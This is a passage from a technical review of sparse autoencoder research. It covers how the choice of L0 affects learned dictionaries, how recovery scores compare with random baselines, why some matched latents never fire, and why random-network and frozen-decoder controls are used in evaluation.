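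The error falls further, to zero, if latent 1 stays on feature 1 and latent 2 turns to the diagonal instead. This is the absorbed code from the "short" example, although the loss here has no L1 penalty. Replacing the penalty with TopK removes shrinkage but not the incentive to combine features.

To see whether training follows this incentive, the researchers planted five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with two active on average. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. With L0 set to 2, the autoencoder learned all five correctly. They then set L0 to 1.8, which is possible with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch and so limits only the average. This autoencoder started from the correct dictionary, which ruled out a bad starting point as the cause of any failure. Training still moved it away from that dictionary,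 and the latents for the other four features each came to include some of the shared one. When the correlations were negative, they included a negative amount of it. With L0 below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features.

The paper also proves that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum whenever some inputs contain more than k features. The proof assumes an autoencoder without offsets and applies to both independent and correlated features. In the experiments, however, mixing disappeared when the correlation was zero. This is probably because the trained autoencoders had an offset, which can supply the average of a missing feature, as it did in the hedging experiment. In practice, therefore, a low L0 does the most damage when features are correlated.

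The 50-feature experiment mentioned earlier, with its true L0 of 11, used 100 dimensions and random correlations between features. The researchers trained autoencoders at three settings:

- At L0 = 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for common features were the worst affected.
- At L0 = 11, the autoencoder learned the true features exactly.
- At L0 = 18, many latents were still correct, but others had become mixtures.

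The autoencoder with the sparsest code thus had the worst dictionary. It also reconstructed the activations better than the correct dictionary did at that L0, so neither of the usual scores would have revealed the problem. At L0 = 18, by contrast, the autoencoder has more active latents than it needs, so it can build a feature out of several wrong directions without losing accuracy.

Every k in Bal's eight-dimensional experiment was above the true L0, so the fall in recovery as k rose fits the result at L0 = 18. The perfect score at k = 4 shows that an L0 well above the true value does not always ruin a dictionary. But Bal's features were independent, and too high an L0 might do more harm when features are correlated.

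### Choosing L0 when the true value is unknown

In a toy model, the experimenter can count the active features. For other networks, *Sparse but Wrong* proposes measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions, which requires only the trained dictionary. If several latents have picked up the same extra feature, their directions become more alike. The researchers therefore train autoencoders at a range of L0 values and look for the value that gives the lowest average similarity.

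In the 50-feature experiment, the measure was lowest at the true L0 of 11. When the dictionary had only 25 latents, it was lowest at 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features, so the right L0 depends on the dictionary's width. When the 50 features were represented in 40 dimensions, the minimum was still at roughly the right L0. In language models, the measure was sometimes nearly flat over a wide range of L0. The researchers recommend it mainly for ruling out an L0 that is too low, and suggest using it alongside other tests.

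I would not expect it to work in two dimensions,

 because there the correct directions may have to overlap more than wrong ones do. The five directions of the pentagon have an average absolute similarity of 0.56. A useless dictionary with three latents along one axis and two along the other scores 0.40, which looks better. The measure also gives the axes and the diagonals the same score in the experiment by Anders and colleagues, for the same reason that the similarity penalty failed there. In eight dimensions, even random directions have an average similarity of 0.29, which could hide a small amount of mixing.

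The direction in which L0 changes during training also matters. The autoencoder learned the correct features when the researchers lowered L0 from 20 to 11, but many latents stayed wrong when they raised it from 2 to 11. Starting high is therefore safer, but a small layer leaves less room to do so. With eight dimensions, it takes little compute to train separate autoencoders at k = 1, 2, 3 and 4, with several seeds each, and check which latents change as k falls.

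Another option is JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets any value below it to zero. In the 50-feature experiment, a JumpReLU autoencoder's L0 stayed close to the true value across a wide range of penalties. Such a plateau would be a useful clue to the true L0 of an unfamiliar layer, but the experiment used perpendicular features, which a layer in superposition doesn't have.

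Matryoshka autoencoders address absorption more directly by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, as well as together with the rest. In the "short" example, if the first group contains only the parent latent, the group's squared error on "short" is 1 when that latent fires and 2 when it does not, so absorption now raises that group's error. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a toy experiment in which this method separated parents from children and an ordinary autoencoder did not.

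But a small first group is itself a narrow autoencoder, so it hedges. Chanin and colleagues proposed balancing hedging against absorption by giving the first group's loss a smaller weight. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents, while larger weights led to hedging and smaller ones to absorption. They also found that one weight cannot always suit every feature, and someone who doesn't know the true features has no direct way to choose it.

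Even a good choice of L0 may not be enough to recover the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, including correlated and hierarchical ones, with 34 active on average. They trained five kinds of autoencoder with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45, and none recovered the features perfectly. The Matryoshka version matched the features best, although it reconstructed the activations poorly. An autoencoder that selects its latents one at a time reconstructed the activations better by exploiting overlaps between features, without learning the features. The dictionaries had fewer latents than there were features, so some hedging was unavoidable, but it would be avoidable with a wide dictionary on a small layer.

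The most dependable remedy on a small layer is often to change the data instead of the autoencoder. An experimenter who controls the network's inputs can include many in which only one property is present. This weakens the correlations that cause hedging and lowers the true L0, and in the two-dimensional example it gives the true features a lower training loss than the alternative. The experimenter must still guess which properties to vary, and the method can't separate a child feature from its parent, because the child never appears without the parent.

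## Does a latent that points along a known feature represent it?

An experimenter who knows the features can check a dictionary by looking for each feature's direction among the decoder directions. However, a close match does not prove that the latent represents the feature. On a small layer, random latents can match many of the features, and a latent that matches a feature almost exactly may never fire when that feature is present.

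### Scoring a dictionary against known features

The usual measure is maximum cosine similarity, the largest cosine between a known feature's direction and any decoder direction. Bal's recovery score is the share of features whose maximum reaches 0.90. The maxima can also be averaged over the features.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge brought the averaged version to sparse autoencoders in Conjecture's 2022 report. They generated each activation directly, without training a network, by summing about five of 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with strengths between 0 and 1. An autoencoder with 512 latents recovered the directions almost completely when the L1 penalty was between about 0.03 and 0.3. Dictionaries up to eight times as wide also worked, but needed larger penalties. The result slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought an autoencoder might reconstruct such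 data well with the wrong directions. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reports a successful replication and mentions two others.

In 256 dimensions, 512 random latents would have an average maximum cosine of about 0.19, so a score near 1 was strong evidence that training had found the planted directions.

Later papers changed the matching rule, which affects the score. Chen and colleagues take the absolute value of the cosine, as does Bal, so a latent pointing exactly opposite to a feature counts as a perfect match. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also use absolute values, but they pair latents with features one to one, so no latent can count for two features. Shi and colleagues note that percentages from different matching rules and data do not measure the same recovery rate.

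A recovery score is also unaffected by latents that match no known feature. In Bal's dictionaries, 22 latents could produce a perfect score regardless of what the other 106 did. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore also report the share of latents that each track a different feature.

### What random latents score

In two dimensions, the 0.90 threshold is almost useless. Every direction is within 22.5 degrees of one of the eight latents in the noise example's ring, which means a cosine of at least 0.92. The ring therefore "recovers" any planted feature, including all five corners of the pentagon, and its average maximum cosine is 0.97. Even eight randomly placed latents would match a given feature about 93% of the time if the sign of the cosine is ignored.

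For more dimensions, we need the distribution of the cosine t between two random directions. *SQ Lower Bounds for Random Sparse Planted Vector Problem* (2023) gives a short derivation. Fix one direction as the north pole of a sphere in d dimensions. The other directions whose cosine with it lies between t and t + dt form a thin band around the sphere. The band's radius is √(1 − t²), so its length, or the higher-dimensional equivalent, is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−2)/2). Its width is dt/√(1 − t²), because the surface slopes. Multiplying the two gives a density proportional to

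(1 − t²)^((d−3)/2).

The constant that makes the total probability 1 is Γ(d/2) / (√π · Γ((d−1)/2)), where Γ is the gamma function, as stated in *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2026). In eight dimensions it equals 16/(5π), or 1.019. The chance that one random latent reaches an absolute cosine of 0.90 with a given feature is then

2 × 1.019 × ∫ (1 − t²)^(5/2) dt from 0.90 to 1 = 0.00094.

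The probability that a single latent points along a given feature by chance is 0.00094, but each of Bal's dictionaries has 128 latents. The probability that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − 0.00094)^128, or about 11%.

The same calculation for other layers and thresholds shows how quickly the chance level changes:

| Dimensions | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
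| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 99% | 82% |
| 8 | 71% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 16 | 1.5% | 0.01% | about 0% |

Bal's TopK autoencoder with k = 13 had a recovery score of 0.11, no better than 128 random directions. The L1 autoencoder with the weakest penalty scored 0.15, which is also indistinguishable from chance with three runs. The TopK autoencoder with k = 4 scored 1.00, far higher than random directions could produce.

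In a wider layer, even a low score can be well above chance. In the 100-dimensional experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, two of the autoencoder designs matched 3 of the 3,200 planted features at a threshold of 0.80. That is a poor result, but a random dictionary would almost certainly have matched none.

Random directions are also a weak baseline when features often occur alone. Suppose the dictionary for Bal's network were just 128 randomly chosen activations, with no training. About 37% of inputs contain exactly one of the 22 kept features, and each of those activations lies along that feature's direction. The dictionary would include at least one such activation for a given feature about 89% of the time. So in this setting, a high recovery score correctly indicates that latents point along the features, but getting one takes little learning.

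### Does the matching latent fire?

Even a match far above chance describes only the latent's decoder direction, and its encoder weights can point elsewhere. For this reason, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats a latent as a pair of directions, one that it reads from the layer and one that it writes back. In a language-model example from *Feature Lottery?* (2026), matching decoder directions between successive stages of training gave cosines of 0.984 to 1.000, even when the latents' firing patterns were unrelated.

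Bal tested the encoders of autoencoders trained on the eight-dimensional network. For each of the 22 kept features, the test takes the latent with the highest absolute cosine and makes three measurements:

- **Firing rate.** The network receives 500 inputs that contain only this feature. The firing rate is the share on which the latent is active.
- **Ablation.** On the same kind of input, Bal sets the latent to zero, decodes the altered code and passes the result through the network's own output layer. The drop in this feature's output, divided by the average change in the other outputs, is the ablation specificity.
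- **Steering.** On inputs without the feature, Bal forces the latent to a fixed value and compares the rise in the feature's output with the changes elsewhere.

If ablating a latent lowers the target output by 0.5 and changes the others by 0.005 on average, the specificity is 100. A specificity near 1 means the target changed about as much as the other outputs. A high value shows that the change was selective, but not that the latent supplied most of the feature. This matters for the k = 4 autoencoder, which uses four latents on nearly every input, even when only one feature is present.

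In the first set of runs, the k = 4 autoencoder had a median ablation specificity of 168.8. The median for k = 13 was exactly zero because the matched latent never fired in 17 of the 22 pairs, and ablating a latent that is already at zero changes nothing. Bal calls such latents causally inert.

Bal's 77% figure for inert matches is 17 of all 22 kept features, each paired with its best available latent, however poor. The abstract says that up to 77% of features passing the 0.90 threshold were inert, but with a recovery score of 0.11, only two or three of the 22 would have passed. Bal identifies only one of the 17 inert matches as above the threshold, feature 20, with a cosine of 0.92. The others would not ordinarily count as recovered, and it's no surprise that a latent pointing somewhere else fails to fire. The k = 4 autoencoder gives clearer evidence, since all 22 of its matches passed and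 two of them never fired despite cosines above 0.9999.

Bal later retrained everything with a fully repeatable procedure and counted inert latents only among the matches that passed:

| | k = 4 | k = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept features recovered at 0.90 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered, but the latent never fired | 2 | 3 |
| Median ablation specificity | 133.8 | 68.3 |
| Median steering specificity | 37.7 | 16.9 |

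Therefore, 9% of the recovered features are inert in the good autoencoder and 17% in the other. On a different build of the same software, the k = 13 counts changed to 19 recovered and 4 inert, because one feature lay very close to both the cosine threshold and the TopK cut-off.

Recovery was perfect at k = 4 both times, but at k = 13 the earlier runs recovered 11% of the features on average and the new run recovered 82%. Bal attributes the change to the repeatable procedure converging to different weights, but changing the seed also gives different weights, and that had moved the score by only a few points. Something else probably differed between the two procedures. Until someone finds out what, the low scores at high k are weak evidence that a high k produces a bad dictionary on a layer like this one.

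The medians in the table include a few features that the network had dropped. Across all 32 features, 24 passed the threshold for k = 4 and 21 for k = 13, so two or three of the ten dropped features also counted as "recovered". A dropped feature's column in W is close to zero but still has a direction, and some latent may happen to point in nearly the same direction. Chance alone would give about one such match per ten dropped features.

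Among the latents that fired, those with a higher cosine tended to have higher ablation specificity. The correlation between cosine and log specificity was 0.86 for k = 4 but only 0.47 for k = 13. Cosine was therefore a less reliable guide to specificity in the worse dictionary, where a researcher would most need to detect bad latents.

### One latent for two opposite features

Both inert matches in the retrained k = 4 autoencoder occur because the toy network stored two features as an antipodal pair, and absolute cosine ignores sign, so the same latent is the best match for both. Features 1 and 8 have a cosine of −0.9998. Latent 78 points along feature 1, fires on every input that contains feature 1 alone, and has an ablation specificity of 535 there. It is also the best match for feature 8, at an absolute cosine of 0.9997, but it never fires for that feature. Features 0 and 5, another antipodal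 pair, likewise share latent 22, which has an absolute cosine of 0.9998 with the feature that never activates it.

If a latent's encoder and decoder directions are both v, with no offsets, feature 1 gives it a positive value and feature 8 gives it a negative one. The ReLU turns the negative value into zero, so the latent responds only to feature 1. But the cosines between v and the two features are +1 and −1, so a score that ignores the sign counts both features as recovered by this one latent.

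All three inert matches in the retrained k = 13 autoencoder also belonged to antipodal pairs. The other software build had one extra inert match, which was not in an antipodal pair. That latent had a cosine of 0.924 and narrowly missed the TopK cutoff, so tiny rounding differences determined whether it fired.

Bal concludes that the autoencoder learned one latent per shared axis, and that better training can't remove the problem because it follows from the geometry. The geometry explains why latent 78 cannot fire for feature 8, but it doesn't rule out other latents firing for it. Feature 8 is present on 5% of inputs, where its average squared strength is 1/3, and its direction has a length of about 1, so failing to reconstruct it would add about 0.017 to the average squared error. The k = 4 autoencoders in Bal's earlier runs had a total error of only 0.011. Unless the retrained one was much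 worse, other latents must be reconstructing feature 8.

Another latent may represent feature 8 properly. If that latent pointed along the feature with a cosine of 0.9990 and fired whenever the feature was present, the matching rule would still select latent 78, whose cosine is 0.9997. The two inert matches could therefore be failures of the matching rule rather than flaws in the dictionary.

Autoencoders in language models often learn both latents. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, examined latents that fire on more than 10% of the text. Many came in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions, so each pair covered both directions along one line. Most latents that fired on over 30% of the text had such a partner. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) attributes the pairs to requiring non-negative activations,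 and notes that they disappear when latents may go negative.

A shortage of latents can leave one side of an axis uncovered. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) planted 128 axes, each with positive and negative values, in a 512-dimensional space. A non-negative autoencoder with 128 latents had half as many as it needed to give each side of each axis its own latent. For each sign, the team calculated the factor that best rescaled the autoencoder's estimates to fit the true values. The ideal factor is 1, but the average was 0.59 for positive values and −0.05 for negative ones, so the estimates carried almost no information about the negative side. With the same number of latents, an autoencoder whose latents could take either sign stayed within about 6% of the ideal on both sides. Bal's dictionaries had 128 latents for 22 features, so they were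 unlikely to be short of latents.

For an autoencoder with non-negative latents, the simplest fix is to keep the sign of the cosine when matching latents to features. Latent 78 then scores −0.9997 on feature 8 and is ruled out. If another latent points in the same direction as feature 8, its firing rate is the one to use; otherwise, feature 8 is correctly counted as not recovered. Keeping the sign also halves the number of chance matches, which lowers the chance level for Bal's dictionaries from 11% to about 6%. Conjecture's original measure used signed cosines, so it would not have matched latent 78 to feature 8.

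For axes that take both signs, Wieciech and colleagues instead find the best latent in each direction and credit the two together. One-to-one matching would also stop latent 78 from counting twice. Bal deliberately avoids it because it would hide cases where one latent best matches two features, which are worth knowing about.

When latents can be negative, as in *AbsTopK* (2025), absolute cosine similarity makes more sense, because one latent can fire for two features that point in opposite directions. These features need not have opposite meanings. Wieciech and colleagues found that people could rarely name an opposition between the positive and negative sides of a latent in language models.

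### Steering with a latent that never fires

Ablating latent 78 has no effect on feature 8, but steering with it works very well. When Bal forced the latent to a negative value, the output for feature 8 rose with a specificity of 310. The same test on feature 5 gave 203, and the three antipodal cases in the k = 13 autoencoder gave 143 to 261. The median specificity across recovered features was 37.7 for k = 4 and 16.9 for k = 13, so latents that never fired for a feature were among the best for steering it.

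This happens because steering bypasses the encoder. Forcing the latent to −1 adds −v to the reconstruction, and −v points along feature 8. The toy network's output layer reads each feature along its own direction in W, so adding −v raises the output for feature 8. The effect is probably so specific because features 1 and 8 are an antipodal pair, and the other features have little component along their shared axis. Adding −v hardly changes the outputs for those other features, and it makes the readout for feature 1 negative, which the ReLU sets to zero.

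In this network, steering is close to a second test of the decoder's direction. It confirms that the direction affects the output layer, but anyone who knows W could predict that from the cosine. The effect also requires a negative latent value, which the autoencoder can never produce. Successful steering is therefore little evidence that the latent represents feature 8.

The sign also matters for steering. Bal's first version of the test always pushed the latent in the positive direction. On a check model whose true match pointed the opposite way, this pushed the output below zero, where the ReLU removed it, so the measured effect was exactly zero. With the sign corrected, the test showed that latents like 78 could steer features they never fired for.

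Bal therefore distinguishes reading a feature from writing it. Watching latent 78 will never reveal feature 8, but the latent's direction can be used to raise the output for that feature. The difference appeared in all five antipodal pairs that Bal examined, though these came from two autoencoders trained on one toy network with one seed each. The tests also presented features one at a time, so they don't show whether a latent still fires when other features are present. The firing rate covers only inputs that contain the feature, so it can't alone rule out a latent that fires on everything. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score latents on synthetic data as classifiers, which counts false alarms as well as misses. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic comparison in which one L0 gave the best directions and another gave the most accurate firing.

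### A small check on GPT-2

Bal ran the same tests on a published autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 small. There were no known features, so Bal wrote eight prompts about each of 83 concepts, from geography to beekeeping, and eight without the concept. Bal used the difference between the two sets' average activations as the concept's direction. Because this direction is only an estimate, Bal lowered the cosine threshold from 0.90 to 0.50.

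Seven concepts passed, and for one of them the matched latent never fired. Bal reports this as 14%, but the 95% confidence interval for one case in seven runs from under 1% to 58%. The evidence that the latent never fired is also weaker here, because it comes from the last word of eight prompts instead of 500 generated inputs. The interventions were much less selective than in the toy network. The median ablation specificity was 1.6, with an interval from 0.05 to 5.3, so it remains possible that ablation affected the target concept no more than the others.

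Another result gives reason to doubt the concept directions themselves. One latent was the nearest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, at cosines from 0.30 to 0.70. Bal suggests that the dictionary may have too few separate directions for its concepts, as with the shared latents in the toy network. Alternatively, the estimated directions could share a component, such as a difference in style between the two sets of prompts. Bal observed that even more concepts shared a latent when many of the prompts followed a single template, which supports the second explanation.

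## Do trained sparse autoencoders score better than random controls?

When a network's features are unknown, researchers often judge latents by how easily a person or a language model can describe them, or by how well interventions on them work. A high score is evidence of features only if a system without those features scores lower. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon in a brain scanner photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time still found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

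The counterpart for a neural network is a copy with random weights, which has learned nothing. The researcher runs the whole analysis on B such copies and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

A small p means random copies rarely do as well. The smallest possible p is about 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100. In one test from the paper, simple classifiers used the layers of the language model BERT to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 random copies.

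### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap and colleagues ran this check on sparse autoencoders, in a study whose earlier title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They used the Pythia language models, which have from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK autoencoders with k = 32 on five versions of them:

- the ordinary trained model
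- the model at the start of training, with its original random weights
- the trained model with every weight replaced by a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place (the vectors that represent each token, a word or piece of a word, at the input) along with the output matrix
- the trained model with a fresh random vector for every occurrence of a token, which is the Gaussian-noise control described earlier

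To score a latent, one language model reads passages where the latent fires and writes a description. A language model then sees passages with some tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the latent fires on those tokens. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The randomised versions' reconstruction scores were also generally closer to the trained model's than to the noise control's.

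The overlap did not extend to the smallest models, where the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. Bricken and colleagues had also found that automated scores could be used to tell a trained one-layer model from a random one.

The latents of the random networks responded mostly to single tokens. One was described as "Adjectives describing size", but in all three of its published example passages it fired on the word "small". The description can predict the latent's firing well while suggesting a more general concept than the latent represents.

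Heap and colleagues therefore used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has three bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models. It was generally lower in the randomised models and did not rise in the same way. The noise control had consistently high entropy, but its descriptions predicted little, so entropy alone does not measure quality. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

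Tests based on known properties can distinguish trained networks from random ones much more clearly. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison on networks that process chess moves, where researchers can check latents against the board. The best dictionaries from the trained network scored 0.48 for how well single latents identified board properties, compared with 0.11 for dictionaries from a random network. When researchers used groups of latents to reconstruct the whole board, the scores were 0.85 for the trained network and 0.01 for the random one.

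That test also needed a control. The rebuilding score was 0.52 even at the trained network's first layer, which held little information about the board. It fell to 0.01 when the researchers ignored pieces on their starting squares, whose positions are easy to guess.

A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reported that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results of Heap and colleagues, but thought the scoring procedure partly explained them. The commenter was not surprised that autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model. That distinction matters more than the scoring procedure, because a random network can pass on features it did not compute.

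### How sparse structure passes through random weights

Suppose the input to a layer is already a sum of a few feature directions, h = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is the sparse code. If the layer multiplies h by a matrix W, the result is

Wh = (WD)z.

The code z has not changed, so each feature is present on the same inputs and at the same strength as before. Its direction is now the matching column of WD.

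The pentagon shows this in two dimensions. If only one feature is active at a time, the activations lie on five rays from the origin. Doubling the first coordinate of every activation moves the ray at 72 degrees to 57 degrees and leaves the ray at 0 degrees in place. The activations still lie on five rays, so an autoencoder with one latent per ray can separate the five features. Almost any random 2 × 2 matrix would also keep the five rays distinct.

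A ReLU can destroy some of this structure on a narrow layer. When applied after the doubling, it maps the ray at 216 degrees to zero, because both of its coordinates are negative, and puts the rays at 0 and 288 degrees on the same axis. Only three distinct directions remain for the five features. A wide random layer loses less, since a feature that one neuron zeroes out can still activate others.

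Text has plenty of sparse structure that a random network can pass on, because each token is absent from most passages. Trained embeddings also carry meaning. In another test from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a linear readout of place-name embeddings explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. After the embeddings passed through all of Pythia-160M's layers with random weights, the readout still explained about 38%.

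*The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for features in a language model's raw dimensions instead of using an autoencoder, found only weak signs of features when the weights were random. In two of its three models, none of 175 candidate features reached the detection threshold after randomisation. In the third, 11 did. The paper attributes the remaining signal to similarities between input embeddings that survive random projections.

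A random network might also create sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed synthetic data through an untrained ReLU network and trained autoencoders on the outputs. Some inputs were sums of a few planted features, and others were Gaussian noise. The two kinds of input differed greatly in how sparsely they could be coded, but their outputs differed only slightly. The untrained network's outputs were therefore fairly sparse for both kinds of input. Heap and colleagues do not determine how much each mechanism contributes in language models.

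### Recovering 3,200 planted features

Comparing against a random network tests whether the features came from training the network. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether training the autoencoder finds the features, using the synthetic data with 3,200 planted features described earlier. Their autoencoders had the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none of the features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. The data therefore contained enough information to find them, but the other three designs failed to use it. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK leaves less room for alternative solutions because it strictly limits the number of active latents for every input, whereas the other designs let that number vary.

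In a more realistic version, the most common feature appeared on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

This bias comes from the training loss, because a rare feature adds little to the average error. If the recovered features were exactly the most common 8%, they would account for about 55% of all feature occurrences. The most common 43% would account for almost 99%. TopK could therefore miss more than half of the features but only about 1% of all feature occurrences.

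The same bias can hide a rare feature on a small layer. In Bal's eight-dimensional network, missing an ordinary feature would add about 0.017 to the average squared error, more than the total error of the best setting. Missing a feature a hundred times rarer would add only 0.00017, too little to notice. An experimenter who can generate inputs can include the rare property more often during training and then check the result at the property's natural frequency.

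TopK's advantage in this test does not show that it is the best design in general, because the ranking evidently depends on training choices as well as on the design. On SynthSAEBench, the larger synthetic test, Korznikov and colleagues again found that TopK matched the planted directions best. At L0 = 20, its average maximum cosine was 0.64, and Matryoshka came last at 0.31. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who built the test, had found that Matryoshka matched the features best.

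### Freezing half of the autoencoder

For language models, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. They used three controls:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions. Training can change when the latents fire, but not what they add to the reconstruction.
- A soft-frozen decoder can move each direction, as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
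- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights. Training can change the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The experiments compared these controls with fully trained autoencoders on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, using dictionaries 32 times as wide as the layer. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK on Gemma's layer 12 at an L0 of 160.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
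|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing test picks the latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other text. It then measures how accurately that latent identifies the concept, where guessing scores 0.5. The causal editing test, RAVEL, copies latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at leaving the others unchanged.

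The fourth comparison used automated interpretability. A language model wrote a description of each latent, and a second model used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate the latent. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90, and the closest controls scored 0.87 to 0.88. The frozen encoder did much worse, with about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders.

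### How random are the frozen controls?

According to the paper's summary, the controls match trained autoencoders in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single control matched the trained autoencoder on every test. In the table, the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one.

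An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it would fail to change the chosen fact but leave all the others alone. The trained autoencoder scored 0.22 above this baseline, and the frozen decoder only about 0.05 above it. On Gemma's layer 19 and on Llama, both trained and frozen autoencoders scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so the test could hardly distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one there.

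The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained one at editing, but it is far from random. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random start. Gemma's layer has 2,304 dimensions, and the closest of 73,728 random directions to any given feature typically has a cosine of only 0.09 with it. Turning that direction 37 degrees towards the feature raises the cosine to about 0.67. Korznikov and colleagues prove that a soft-frozen latent is extremely unlikely to align exactly with a given feature, but their proof does not rule out partial alignment, which may be enough to detect the feature or steer with it.

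Their test with tighter limits supports this reading. The editing score was 0.73 at a minimum cosine of 0.80, 0.71 at 0.90, and 0.68 at 0.95. It fell to 0.56 when the decoder was frozen at the same kind of random directions. Learning the directions therefore improved editing, though a small amount of movement achieved most of the gain. The probing score changed much less, from 0.66 to 0.64 across the three limits, and was 0.67 with the frozen decoder.

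Every control still trains part of the autoencoder. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder learns which of tens of thousands of directions to combine, and when the encoder is frozen, the decoder learns what each firing pattern should contribute to the reconstruction. Shi and colleagues therefore argue that the controls limit what a score can establish about learned directions but do not show that the autoencoder learned nothing.

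The statistics also don't support a general claim that trained autoencoders and frozen controls score equally. Across both designs and all three layers, trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance than frozen controls in all 30 comparisons. They also scored significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds per setting, real differences could easily have gone undetected in the remaining comparisons.

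Shi and colleagues report that a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained dictionaries on a more demanding causal test. The test comes from Makelov and colleagues, who studied how GPT-2 small predicts the name that completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. They checked whether changing a few latents could have the same effect on the answer as changing the names in the prompt.

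The scores that fail to separate trained from frozen autoencoders are poor evidence of features, even if the frozen ones have learned something. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) tested its own result against a random control. A trained dictionary had detected a consistent change in a language model's activations after fine-tuning, far larger than the variation between training runs. A random dictionary of the same width and sparsity detected the change just as clearly. The paper therefore concludes that the change is real but is not evidence about the trained autoencoder's features. It tried only one random dictionary, so it does not claim that every random dictionary would detect the change.

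### Problems with automated interpretability scores

A trained autoencoder may also fail to beat a control because the score is noisy or badly designed. In an audit described by Shi and colleagues, real differences between dictionaries were only 1.8 times as large as the noise in automated interpretability scores. For the best probing score, the ratio was 5.4 to 6.6. Another score, which tests whether removing a few latents removes an unwanted correlation, ranked a dictionary of exact planted features below 11 of 35 trained ones. Comparisons with random controls would not have revealed that error, because detecting it requires a dictionary known to be correct.

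Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, identify two further problems. First, randomly chosen test passages can hide errors in a latent's description. Suppose a latent fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, both rare, but its description mentions only Socrates. A random sample of passages will probably contain neither, in which case a judge who always predicts "does not fire" gets a perfect score. Second, averages give every latent the same weight, although some latents are much more active than others. In the dictionaries they examined, the ten most frequently firing latents typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input.

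In their alternative test, a language model gets three passages, on which a latent fires weakly, moderately and strongly, and ranks them by how strongly the latent fires, using only the latent's description. Guessing gets the whole order right one time in six. They also group latents by dominance, the average share of an input's total activation that comes from a given latent.

Across more than 600 autoencoders, the most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small and was not significant for JumpReLU or Gated autoencoders. It persisted when Zhang and Wang changed the language models or compared latents that fired equally often. The dominant latents were also more likely to have near-duplicates in the same dictionary. In 210 autoencoders trained on synthetic data, where judging the result did not require a language model, the dominant latents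 again responded less cleanly to single concepts.

These comparisons are between latents in trained dictionaries, so they do not show how much of any score depends on training. The average score can also be high even when the latents that matter most score poorly. Reporting each latent's score beside its dominance avoids this problem and is easy on a small layer.

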